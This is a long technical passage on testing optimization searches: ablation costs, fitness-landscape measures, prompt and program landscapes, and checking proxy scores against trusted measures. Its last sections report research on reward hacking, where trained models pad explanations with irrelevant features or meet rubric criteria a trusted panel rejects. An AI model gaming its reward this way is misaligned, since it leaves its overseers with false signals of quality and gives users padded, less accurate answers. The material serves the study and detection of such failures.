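| Method | Evaluations | 3 parts | 12 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | $d+1$ | 4 | 13 |
| Removing every part and every pair | $1+d+d(d-1)/2$ | 7 | 79 |
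| Morris, 10 walks | $10(d+1)$ | 40 | 130 |
| Every on/off combination | $2^d$ | 8 | 4,096 |
| Sobol, 1,000 samples | $1{,}000(d+2)$ | 5,000 | 14,000 |

The 12-part figures match *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012), which puts variance-based indices for a 12-input model at 14,000 runs or more, about a hundred times as many as a Morris analysis. For up to 13 parts that are either on or off, trying every combination takes fewer runs than sampling for Sobol indices, and it gives exact answers if the score has no noise. Sobol indices are more useful for settings that vary continuously, such as temperature.

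An emulator, a statistical model that predicts the score from the settings, can reduce the number of runs needed. Francom and Nachtsheim analyzed a model of material strength with ten inputs, and the sensitivity indices from an emulator built on 1,000 runs matched those from a standard method that used two million. An emulator needs numerical settings and a fairly regular score, so it suits weights and thresholds better than rewritten prompts.

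Noise can look like an interaction. If each evaluation has an error of 5 points, even the worked example would have a $\sigma$ of about 7, because each effect is the difference between two noisy scores. Evaluating one combination several times shows how much of $\sigma$ to expect from noise.

Interactions also affect how to read the study of 30 design choices, since it mostly switched them on one at a time. Its researchers later built a stronger system by adding five things to RDA. One of these, asking the language model to describe the intent behind each reward, had shown no clear benefit by itself. It may work better with the others, or it may have been selected by chance, since the researchers tried only 24 configurations with a few runs each.

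For most searches, a compromise that needs few evaluations is to remove each part from the complete candidate and add each part to the bare one. With 12 parts, this takes 26 evaluations, plus repeats if the score is noisy. If removing a part lowers the score about as much as adding it raises the score, the part probably works independently of the others. If the two changes differ by more than the noise, as they do for the tool and its instructions, the next step is to test that part in pairs with the other parts that show such a difference.

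## Testing whether small changes lead to better scores

Removing parts from a finished candidate shows what its score depends on, but a search usually starts from mediocre candidates and improves them one change at a time. Whether this works depends on how scores compare between candidates that are one change apart, which a random sample doesn't show. For example, suppose each of the 1,024 ten-bit strings is scored by its value as a binary number, from 0 to 1,023. Changing any 0 to a 1 raises the score, so a search that flips one bit at a time and keeps only improvements always reaches the highest score.

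Shuffling the scores among the strings leaves the histogram, spread and reliability unchanged, but knowing a string's score no longer helps to predict its neighbors' scores. Each string then has a one in eleven chance of scoring higher than all ten of its neighbors, so about 93 strings are peaks where a climber gets stuck. Since the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary computation have developed measures to distinguish such cases, in a field known as fitness-landscape analysis.

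### Three small landscapes

Three scoring functions on ten-bit strings show what the measures detect. In each, the best string is all ones, and a move flips one random bit.

- **Counting ones:** the score is the number of ones.
- **Lone peak:** all ones scores 1 and every other string scores 0.
- **Trap:** all ones scores 10, and every other string scores 9 minus its number of ones. All zeros therefore scores 9, while a string with nine ones scores 0.

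The table gives the values over all 1,024 strings, with the shuffled scores for comparison.

| Measure | Counting ones | Lone peak | Trap | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step autocorrelation | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.76 | about 0 |
| Neutral moves | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Improving moves | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| Fitness-distance correlation | −1.00 | −0.10 | +0.98 | about 0 |
| Information content | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

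A pilot would provide less information than this. On the lone peak, 50 randomly sampled strings all score zero 95 percent of the time, and both correlations are then undefined because calculating them requires dividing zero by zero.

### Correlation along a random walk

Weinberger proposed a measure of ruggedness in 1990 that needs no knowledge of the best candidate. Start from a random candidate, make a random move of the kind the search will use, score the result, and continue from there whether or not the score improved. After $k$ scores $f_1,\dots,f_k$ with mean $\bar f$, the autocorrelation at a distance of $s$ moves is

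$$r(s) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k-s}(f_i-\bar f)(f_{i+s}-\bar f)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i-\bar f)^2}.$$

A value of $r(1)$ near 1 means that neighbors have similar scores, and a value near 0 means that the score after one move is as unpredictable as the score of a new random candidate. For example, suppose the score is the number of ones in a 10-bit string, which averages 5. If a string has eight ones, a random flip removes a one 80 percent of the time and adds one 20 percent of the time, so the expected score falls from 8 to 7.4. Each move multiplies the expected distance above average by 0.8, here from 3 to 2.4, and this factor is the autocorrelation $r(1)$.

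The correlation length converts this into a number of moves. Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid Beamforming for RIS-Aided Communications*, give it as

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{\ln|r(1)|},$$

which is 4.5 moves for counting ones and 3.7 for the trap. They used 100,000 walks of 200 steps each, which is only practical when evaluations are very cheap.

The test can also use separate pairs, each made up of a parent and its altered copy, and measure the correlation between their scores. In *Permutation-based Reasoning and Intelligence Search Method (PRISM)*, Mambwe (2026) studied problems where only the order of the parts can change, so a search can swap two parts, move one part or reverse a stretch of them. With 100 pairs for each kind of move, choosing the move with the highest correlation identified the one that suited the landscape 92.5 percent of the time. A correlation from 100 pairs has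 a standard error of up to 0.1, so 100 pairs are enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.8 from 0, but not 0.1 from 0.

Noise makes a landscape look more rugged than it is. If the errors are independent, the measured correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the reliability. The 100-question test of prompts has a reliability of 0.14, so a true correlation of 0.8 would be measured as 0.11. Dividing by the reliability corrects this on average, but with 100 pairs the margin of error would be very large.

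Autocorrelation doesn't show which way the slopes lead, so the trap looks almost as good by this measure as counting ones. Nearly all the steps of a random walk also land on ordinary candidates. When the score counts ones, only about 1 percent of the steps land on a string with nine or more ones, where the last part of a search takes place.

High correlation isn't strictly necessary either. Better parents may have children whose scores are no higher on average but vary more, so the best children still score higher. A search keeps only the best children, so the average matters less. In *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (1995), Lee Altenberg showed that beating random search requires a correlation between parents' scores and the upper tail of their children's scores.

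### Counting neutral and improving moves

The most direct check is to make small changes and count how many help. If $V(x)$ is the set of candidates one move away from $x$, the shares of neutral and improving moves are

$$\frac{|\{y\in V(x): f(y)=f(x)\}|}{|V(x)|} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|\{y\in V(x): f(y)>f(x)\}|}{|V(x)|}.$$

When there are too many neighbors to score, a random sample of moves gives an estimate of the share that improve the score. Even if none of 100 sampled moves improves it, the true share could be about 3 percent.

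The share of moves that improve the score is more informative when the moves start from good candidates, where a search needs improvements, than when it is averaged over the whole landscape. If no two neighbors have equal scores and every move can be undone, each move that improves the score has a reverse move that worsens it. The average over the whole landscape is then exactly 50 percent, even for shuffled scores.

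Comparing small changes with fresh random candidates shows whether it helps to search near a good candidate. For a ten-bit string with eight ones, flipping a random bit increases the count 20 percent of the time, while a new random string has a higher count only 1.1 percent of the time. A small change is therefore almost 20 times as likely to improve the score. With shuffled scores, the two rates are equal, so a search gains nothing by staying near its good candidates.

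When a score is noisy, about half of all neutral changes look like improvements, so apparent improvements need to be scored again. The size of the gains matters too. Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, notes that very small changes to continuous settings improve the score about half the time but gain little. For a broad class of problems with continuous settings, progress is fastest when about one change in five helps. He also cites "long path" problems, where an improving change is always available but the route to the best candidate is extremely long.

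The trap also passes this test. A string with two ones scores 7, and 20 percent of the moves from it improve the score, all of which lead toward the string of all zeros.

### Distance to the best candidate

Forrest and Jones introduced a measure in 1995 that does detect the trap. Fitness-distance correlation (FDC) takes a random sample of $m$ candidates with scores $f_i$ and distances $d_i$ to the best candidate, and computes

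$$\text{FDC} = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(f_i-\bar f)(d_i-\bar d)}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_d},$$

where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_d$ are the standard deviations of the scores and distances. For bit strings, the distance is usually the number of differing bits. An FDC of −0.15 or below suggests an easy problem, because scores rise toward the best candidate. At 0.15 or above, scores tend to rise away from it, so the landscape is deceptive. Values in between suggest a difficult problem, but Beaudoin, Verel and colleagues (2006), in *Deceptiveness and Neutrality The ND Family of Fitness Landscapes*, call such cases hard to predict and recommend looking at a scatter plot of score against distance. Jones chose the thresholds from experience.

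Altenberg built a counterexample in which the scatter plot doesn't help either. The score of a bit string falls with the number of places where a 0 is next to a 1, adjusted so that it has no visible relation to the distance from all ones. The FDC is practically zero. But a genetic algorithm that only used crossover, which joins the beginning of one string to the end of another, found all ones quite easily:

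| Length of string | Runs that succeeded | Average evaluations when successful | Share of all strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 100% | 56,300 | 0.3% |
| 32 bits | 93% | 164,000 | 0.004% |
| 50 bits | 41% | about 1,000,000 | 0.0000001% |

Crossover can join a string that begins with a long run of ones to one that ends with a long run of ones, which removes several switches at once. When Altenberg measured distance by the number of crossovers needed, the correlation became clearly negative and gave the right prediction, as expected, since he had designed the score around that distance. With single-bit changes instead of crossover, the search got stuck on strings that were half zeros and half ones, and never found all ones. So the distance should reflect the moves the search will make.

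Whether a score is deceptive also depends on the moves the search can make. If a search on the trap could flip all ten bits at once, it could go straight from all zeros to all ones.

#### When nobody knows the best candidate

A more basic problem with using FDC as a check before a search is that it requires the best candidates to be known already. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) notes that FDC isn't a predictive measure for this reason. Yan and colleagues, who studied panels of adjustable elements that reflect radio signals, didn't know the best candidate, so they substituted the best result from 100 runs of a genetic algorithm, each with 200 candidates and up to 10,000 generations. That could take 200 million evaluations, far more than is practical for most searches, let alone a pilot.

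A substitute can also hide the deception that FDC is supposed to reveal. Suppose someone searches the trap, reaches all zeros and assumes that this is the best string. The scores of nearly all strings fall steadily with distance from all zeros, so the FDC is close to −1 and the trap looks like an ideal landscape. The mistake matters little here, because all zeros scores 9 out of 10, but on other problems the substitute may score far below the best string.

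If the team has a reference candidate, it is a better starting point. Altenberg applied random mutations to the known best string and plotted the scores generation by generation. On the trap, flipping one more bit at a time gives scores of 10, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The scores rise steadily after the first flip, so a search moving toward the best string would get lower scores until its last step. This is similar to damaging a good candidate in stages, but it uses the search's own moves, so it tests the routes the search could take.

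Another measure, dispersion, can be calculated without knowing the best possible candidate. It compares the distances among the best candidates in a sample with the distances among all candidates in the sample. When the score is the number of ones, the 56 strings with at least eight ones differ by 3.0 bits on average, compared with 5.0 for all strings. If the best candidates are no closer together than the others, a search has no promising region to focus on. Dispersion can't expose the trap, because the trap's high-scoring strings also cluster, mostly around all zeros.

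*Towards the Inferrence of Structural Similarity of Combinatorial Landscapes* (Huang and Li, 2023) describes exploratory landscape analysis, a combination of many such measures that the software package flacco implements. It also describes local optima networks, maps whose points are the peaks and whose links show how a search can get from one peak to another. These networks show much more than a single correlation, but building one requires many local searches, so they are better suited to studying a type of problem than to a quick check.

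### Plateaus and information content

Huynen and colleagues, cited by Vuculescu and colleagues, argue that an FDC near zero doesn't always mean that a problem is hard. If flat ridges connect the local peaks, a search that accepts ties can leave a peak along a ridge without losing any score, so the peaks no longer trap it.

Beaudoin and colleagues tested how plateaus and deception interact. They divided all 16-bit strings into connected groups with equal scores and varied how many neutral neighbors, meaning neighbors with the same score, a string had. They assigned the scores so that they led either toward the best group (easy landscapes) or away from it (deceptive landscapes), then ran a genetic algorithm with 50 candidates for 50 generations. With up to about five neutral neighbors per string, the easy landscapes stayed fully easy and the deceptive ones fully deceptive. Above seven, the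 success rate was about 70 percent on both, so neutrality had made the deceptive landscapes easier and the easy ones harder.

Part of this effect probably comes from the design. More neutral neighbors mean larger groups, which makes the best group easier for any search to find. Larger groups also spread over more of the landscape, and because each group's score depended on its central position, the misleading slopes became weaker.

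Information content tries to capture plateaus and ruggedness together. It replaces each step of a random walk with a symbol: up if the score rises by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$, down if it falls by more than $\varepsilon$, and flat otherwise. With $P_{[pq]}$ as the share of consecutive steps in which symbol $q$ follows symbol $p$,

$$H(\varepsilon) = -\sum_{p\neq q} P_{[pq]}\log_6 P_{[pq]}.$$

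There are six ordered pairs of different symbols, so the logarithm to base 6 gives a maximum of 1. A completely flat walk gives 0.

With $\varepsilon = 0$, the measure uses only the direction of each change, so the table has almost the same value for counting ones (0.40) as for shuffled scores (0.41). Raising $\varepsilon$ to a tenth of the score's range separates them, because every step is then flat for counting ones, but only about a fifth of the steps are flat for shuffled scores. A single value of $\varepsilon$ can mislead, so it is better to compute the measure for several.

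#### Plateaus in software testing

In software testing, ignoring plateaus can reverse what a measure means. Automatic test generators try to make a program take every branch, meaning each outcome of each condition in its code. For the condition `x == 42`, the usual score is the distance $|x-42|$, which gives a search a slope to follow. If the program stores the comparison's result in a true-or-false variable and tests that variable, the slope becomes a plateau.

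Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025), in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, repeated an earlier study of this on 23 web services, using the test generator EvoMaster. They made 30 random walks of 1,000 steps on each service and recorded the score of every branch at every step. They also ran EvoMaster's evolutionary algorithm 30 times. A branch counted as covered in a run if any test triggered it, and the table groups 7,029 branches by how often they were covered.

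| Branches | Number | Autocorrelation | Longest flat stretch (share of walk) | Information content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered in at least half the runs by both methods | 1,429 | 0.76 | 65% | 0.099 |
| By the evolutionary algorithm only | 1,047 | 0.91 | 92% | 0.029 |
| By the random walk only | 116 | 0.79 | 64% | 0.090 |
| By neither | 4,437 | 0.98 | 98% | 0.005 |

The branches in the last row were the hardest because their scores barely changed, although their high autocorrelation would usually mean they were the easiest. Across all the branches, the success rate had a correlation of −0.58 with autocorrelation and 0.60 with information content. Autocorrelation is undefined when the score never changes, but the averages close to 1 suggest that such walks were counted as perfectly correlated.

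Sahin and colleagues conclude that ruggedness seemed to make these branches easier to cover. A more cautious reading is that any change in the score helped, because they computed information content with $\varepsilon = 0$, which on such flat landscapes mainly shows whether the score changes at all. Anyone using autocorrelation should therefore check the share of neutral moves first.

Most branches tested whether an integer was zero, which is how Java's compiler translates true-or-false conditions. The branches also belonged to different parts of each service, so many tests never reached a given branch and scored 0 on it. The original study, which tested individual parts of programs directly, found much shorter plateaus but the same overall pattern, with high autocorrelation on the hardest branches. Despite the plateaus, the evolutionary algorithm covered 47 percent of the lines of code on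 average, compared with 31 percent for the random walk, because some branches had enough slopes for it to follow.

### Landscapes of prompts

Mambwe tested every possible order of six one-sentence prompt instructions for solving school mathematics problems: restate the problem, identify what is given, plan, compute, check, and answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite attempted the same 32 problems with each of the 720 orders. Accuracy ranged from 6.3 to 96.9 percent. In the three worst orders, the instruction to answer came before the instruction to compute.

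Moving one instruction to another position gave an autocorrelation of 0.55, higher than swapping two instructions (0.41) or reversing a stretch of them (0.30). The FDC was −0.35. Both measures suggested that small changes could lead a search to better scores, but an evolutionary search needed 9.9 evaluations on average to find a best order, while random sampling needed 10.8, a difference well within the noise. A search could save few evaluations because 60 of the 720 orders tied for first place, and random sampling finds one of them after about 12 tries. More questions would probably have broken some of the ties, since 32 questions can't distinguish orders that differ by less than 3 percentage points.

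On another landscape, Mambwe found that an evolutionary search did worse than random sampling. The candidates were the 5,040 orders of seven neural network components, 14 of which were optimal. With equal budgets, the evolutionary search found an optimum in 19 of 40 runs and random sampling in 30 of 40. One-step autocorrelation was between 0.00 and 0.06 and the fitness-distance correlation was −0.06, so small changes gave the search almost no information and it should have roughly matched random sampling. It did worse because its population had collapsed onto too few candidates. Larger populations and stronger mutation fixed the collapse, but the search still needed 384 evaluations on average, against 318 for random sampling.

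Mambwe turned these results into rules. If the scores barely vary or many candidates tie for the top, Mambwe recommends either improving the evaluation or taking a modest sample and stopping. If FDC is clearly negative, a structured search may help, and it should use the move with the highest autocorrelation. Mambwe recommends random sampling if FDC is near zero and avoiding local search if it is strongly positive. Altenberg's counterexample shows that the rule for values near zero can fail, and substituting the best candidate in the pilot for the true optimum brings back the problem with the trap. Mambwe also registered 18 forecasts about neural network designs before seeing the outcomes. Thirteen were right, and in some of the misses a search won although the rules had predicted no advantage.

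Free-form prompts have no natural list of moves, but a language model can convert each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings are close together. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used a tool from geology on such distances. The semivariogram is

$$\gamma(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-f(y))^2\right]$$

over pairs of prompts $x$ and $y$ at distance $d$. It typically rises with distance and levels off where one prompt's accuracy no longer helps to predict the other's. That distance is called the range. The height of the curve near zero distance is also informative, because it includes the measurement noise.

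The distance in meaning over which prompts' accuracy stayed correlated was about four times as large for labeling financial terms as for writing financial formulas or operating apps. This measure can reuse scores already collected in a pilot. But distance in meaning may not match the changes a search makes, and SAGE cites earlier evidence that changing only a prompt's formatting can strongly affect accuracy.

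SAGE also compared three search methods and concluded that ruggedness alone didn't predict which would win, since different methods won on the two rugged tasks. But the three methods finished within 2 percentage points of one another on each task, and the test sets had 168 to 441 items, so the comparison can't show which method was best or whether ruggedness alone predicts it.

### Programs, and the models that rewrite them

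*Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* uses the records of searches with up to 2,000 evaluations to map programs, linking each one to the versions that a language model produced from it. On most of the heuristic-design tasks, about 80 percent of the programs scored in the best fifth of the range. When the task was to find a formula for bacterial growth, 98 percent scored far from the best, because small edits to a formula often changed its predictions drastically.

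On MountainCar, where many different programs get the same score for failing completely, the scores again fell into two groups. Most programs did badly, a few did extremely well, and hardly any were in between. A search on such a task depends on one lucky rewrite, so making many different attempts is probably more useful than refining the failures. The search had already favored the programs in these records, so their scores don't show how a random sample would score.

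The share of improving moves also appears to explain why some language models are better at this kind of search. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 models on eight tasks and found that successful runs produced new bests frequently. They also examined about 72,000 individual rewrites from tasks such as planning routes, packing bins, finding equations and improving prompts. They call the share of valid rewrites that beat their parents the "local refinement rate".

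A model with a refinement rate one standard deviation above average finished about half a standard deviation higher, after allowing for its initial skill and the size of its changes. Adding this rate to the analysis increased the share of variation explained from 20 to 37 percent. It also removed the apparent harm from large changes, which suggests that they did worse because they improved on their parents less often.

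The best runs made many small improvements while their candidates became more alike. Weaker models kept producing novel candidates without making progress. Novelty by itself didn't predict success, and it helped only while the candidates stayed close together.

To test whether refinement causes success, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of a good refiner's rewrites with those of a model that had similar initial skill but refined poorly. As the replaced share grew, results fell sharply on a 60-city route problem and on bin packing, and less consistently on a prompt task. They acknowledge that the swap may have changed other things too, but it is better evidence than the correlation. Someone choosing a model could learn more from 100 trial rewrites of a few decent candidate solutions than from another comparison of first attempts. All the models should rewrite the same solutions, since poor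 ones are easier to improve.

### A short trial climb

A pilot that tries five small changes on each of 20 candidates produces 100 pairs of original and changed candidates. These pairs give the correlation between neighbors' scores, the shares of neutral and improving changes, and the typical size of a gain. If half of the 20 candidates are chosen at random and half from the best so far, the pilot also shows whether improvements become rare as scores rise. The scores of the original pilot sample show how often a fresh candidate would have done as well as a changed one.

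If the results are unclear, a few short climbs can test the search directly. Suppose a team makes ten climbs on counting ones, using 210 evaluations in total. Each climb starts from a random string, tries 20 single-bit flips and keeps those that raise the score. Each has about an even chance of reaching all ones, so at least one almost certainly will, whereas 210 random strings include all ones less than 20 percent of the time. With shuffled scores, climbing has no such advantage.

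On the trap, the same ten climbs almost certainly reach all zeros and a score of 9, and you can't tell from their scores that a 10 exists. If climbs from many different starts stop well below the score of a reference candidate, the search needs different moves or a different score, because more evaluations of the same kind will probably end in the same place.

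## Checking that better scores mean better candidates

Short climbs show whether a search can raise the score, but a higher score is only useful if quality rises with it. Most scores are proxies for a quality that is too slow or expensive to measure every time. A proxy can give candidates a wide range of scores, produce the same scores on every run, and still rank the candidates in the wrong order.

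*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where true quality can be calculated exactly. A language model had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that decided the outcome. The exact score penalizes both missing and irrelevant features. One of the proxies checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that adds five irrelevant features to the three that matter gets the same full marks as one that names only those three.

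### Comparing the score with a trusted measure

The way to catch this is to score some candidates with a slower measure that people have better reason to trust, such as expert review or a much larger test:

1. Score the pilot sample with both the proxy and the trusted measure. Human judges shouldn't see the proxy's scores.
2. Rank the candidates by each measure and compute the correlation between the two rankings.
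3. Repeat step 2 with the top candidates alone, because a search mostly has to choose among those.
4. Read the candidates on which the two measures disagree most.

The usual rank correlation is Spearman's. For $n$ candidates without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s two ranks. Here is an invented example with ten candidates, where 10 is the best rank.

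| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by proxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank by trusted measure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so the correlation is $1 - 60/990 = 0.94$. For G to J alone, it is $1 - 60/60 = 0$. The proxy is very good for rejecting bad candidates but useless for choosing among good ones. The candidate it scores highest, J, is only third best.

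Arunkumar and colleagues use a related number, the selection error, which is the share of pairs in which the proxy ranks the worse candidate higher, counting ties as half. In the example, the proxy gets 3 of 45 pairs wrong overall, or 7 percent, but 3 of the 6 pairs among the top four. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022) suggests measures that evaluate only a proxy's top picks, since a search is meant to find the best candidates.

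The trusted measure is also noisy, which lowers the correlation. On average, the measured correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the proxy has a reliability of 0.8 and an expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a true correlation of 1 would give a measured correlation of only 0.63. Having a second expert rate the same candidates shows how much of the disagreement comes from noise in the expert ratings.

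If the trusted measure is practical to apply to every candidate, the team should use it instead of the score. Usually it isn't. If an expert needs 15 minutes per candidate, reviewing 80 candidates to check the score takes 20 hours, while reviewing all 5,000 candidates in a search would take 1,250. As a compromise, the team can rank candidates by score and then apply the trusted measure to the top few. In the example, reviewing the four highest-scoring candidates would find candidate I, the true best.

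### Why errors at the top do the most harm

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed how the location of a proxy's errors affects training. They assume that training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. The next table applies their formula to outputs whose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One faulty proxy reverses the order of the worst 30 percent of outputs, and the other reverses the best 30 percent. Both have a rank correlation of 0.95 with true quality.

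| Optimization | Correct ranking | Worst 30% reversed | Best 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weak ($\beta = 0.5$) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Medium ($\beta = 0.1$) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Strong ($\beta = 0.01$) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Scoring errors among bad outputs hardly matter because the model soon stops producing them during training. When the errors are among the best outputs, true quality rises at first and then falls. Under weak optimization, the three columns are almost identical.

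Real proxies do seem to be less accurate at ranking the best candidates. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria, for each of 1,000 prompts, and compared the rubric scores with GPT-4.1's own preferences between pairs of answers. The two agreed on 66.2 percent of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3 percent of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as disagreement, so the rubrics weren't necessarily worse than guessing, but a tie doesn't help a search choose between answers. Models trained for a long time on such rubrics peaked early and then declined.

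*Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports the same pattern for formulas that predict, before training, how accurate a neural network will be. For most formulas, the correlation with true accuracy dropped considerably among the top 5 percent of networks. On one image benchmark, the best network was 73.5 percent accurate. The network with the most parameters reached 71.1 percent, and the one picked by a gradient-based formula reached 60.0 percent.

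Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the top candidates are more alike. If both measures are normally distributed with a correlation of $r$, the expected correlation within the top group is

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}},$$

where $u$ is the group's standard deviation, on the measure that defines the group, divided by everyone's. For the top 5 percent, $u$ is 0.37, so a correlation of 0.80 falls to 0.44 even if the proxy is equally accurate everywhere. A correlation well below this expected value is a warning, but a drop alone isn't.

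Small samples are another difficulty. A correlation computed from the top ten of 50 candidates has a standard error of about 0.33, which is too large to distinguish 0.44 from zero. Since the proxy is easy to run, a better plan is to score 500 candidates with it, then apply the trusted measure to the top 30 and another 30 drawn at random. This takes only ten more trusted evaluations than applying the trusted measure to all 50, and it reduces the standard error for the top group to about 0.19.

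For reward models, published benchmark accuracy is a poor substitute for this check. *R-Align* (2026) compared reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, the accuracy of their verdicts correlated at only 0.37 with the results of training with them, while a score that also checked the reasoning correlated at 0.95. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found accuracy more useful when the reward model only picks the best of several answers. For reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the trained model came from the same family. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead if the benchmark's answers differ from those the trained model writes.

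### Features that shouldn't matter

The pilot scores can also show whether the proxy rewards something irrelevant, by correlating irrelevant features with the proxy score. For written answers, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists features that a short script can count, including characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between reward and answer length of 0.27, 0.30 and 0.37 in three comparisons. An attempted correction raised the 0.37 to 0.44.

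Longer answers may really be better, so such a correlation is not necessarily a fault. The trusted measure helps here too. If $r_{PL}$ is the correlation between proxy and length, $r_{PT}$ between proxy and trusted measure, and $r_{LT}$ between length and trusted measure, the link between proxy and length that quality does not explain is the partial correlation

$$\frac{r_{PL} - r_{PT}\,r_{LT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{PT}^2)(1-r_{LT}^2)}}.$$

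Suppose $r_{PL}$ is 0.5 and $r_{PT}$ is 0.7. If experts also tend to favor longer answers, with $r_{LT} = 0.6$, the partial correlation is 0.14 and length is probably not a problem. If $r_{LT}$ is only 0.2, the partial correlation is 0.51, and a search would probably produce padding.

After one feature is fixed, all the others are worth checking again. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length can push optimization toward other features, such as flattery and a confident tone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a length correction didn't prevent the eventual decline in quality and may have worsened it.

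The check only covers features someone thought to count. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model on the proxy that ignores irrelevant features, its explanations came to name an average of 7.5 features in one run and 8.6 in the other. Their word counts stayed unremarkable, so checking for length would have missed the padding.

### A short trial with both measures

The most informative check is to optimize against the proxy for a while and track the trusted measure. The team saves the best candidate, or the current model, at regular intervals, scores each saved version with both measures, and plots the two curves together. The proxy curve will almost always rise. Selection inflates the winner's proxy score, so a gap between the curves isn't alarming in itself. The warning sign is a trusted curve that levels off or falls while the proxy curve keeps rising.

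Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known curves of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the trusted measure. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. As they optimized language models against these proxies, the trusted score rose and then fell.

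They measured the amount of optimization as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's. When the search picks the best of $n$ outputs, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and the trusted score closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. This peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 outputs, and choosing from more than that makes the winner worse. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data from up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. For reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ fitted better.

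They also point out that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because it shrinks the winner's real lead without reversing it. A fall in the trusted curve therefore suggests that the proxy is rewarding the wrong thing.

Training a proxy on more data lets it take a search further, but only slightly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a trusted model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in trusted score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This quantity rises by only 40 percent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the gain grows slowly under either curve.

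#### When the curves separate

Arunkumar and colleagues measured selection errors, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each score. Before training, the model's explanations had a true score of 0.731.

| Score used for training | Selection error beforehand | True score afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score (average of two runs) | 0 | 0.871 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844 |
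| Ignores irrelevant features, rewards finding relevant ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Ignores irrelevant features, rewards naming enough of them | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |

In the run that ended at 0.667, the proxy score reached 0.940. The last proxy had the worst selection error but did less damage, because nearly all answers got full marks and 137 of the 150 steps had no reward signal. The selection error is therefore best read alongside the spread of scores. The proxy that rewards naming enough features also did harm in all ten replication runs, though the amount varied too much to predict. The check worked partly because the researchers tested the proxies on padded explanations they had written, which included more extreme cases than a sample of the model's ordinary answers would have.

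*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with medical and science questions. Either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive one, decided which rubric criteria each answer met. Three frontier models served as the trusted panel. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent.

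With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward leveled off. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini graded as newly met, the share that all three panel models rejected grew from 39 to 65 percent. With the stronger grader, that share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

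Even the stronger judge rewarded the wrong thing, because the rubrics were incomplete. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when it judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but also less accurate and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubric weight was for including things, and very little was for avoiding errors. A trusted measure that uses the same rubric as the proxy can't reveal this kind of fault.

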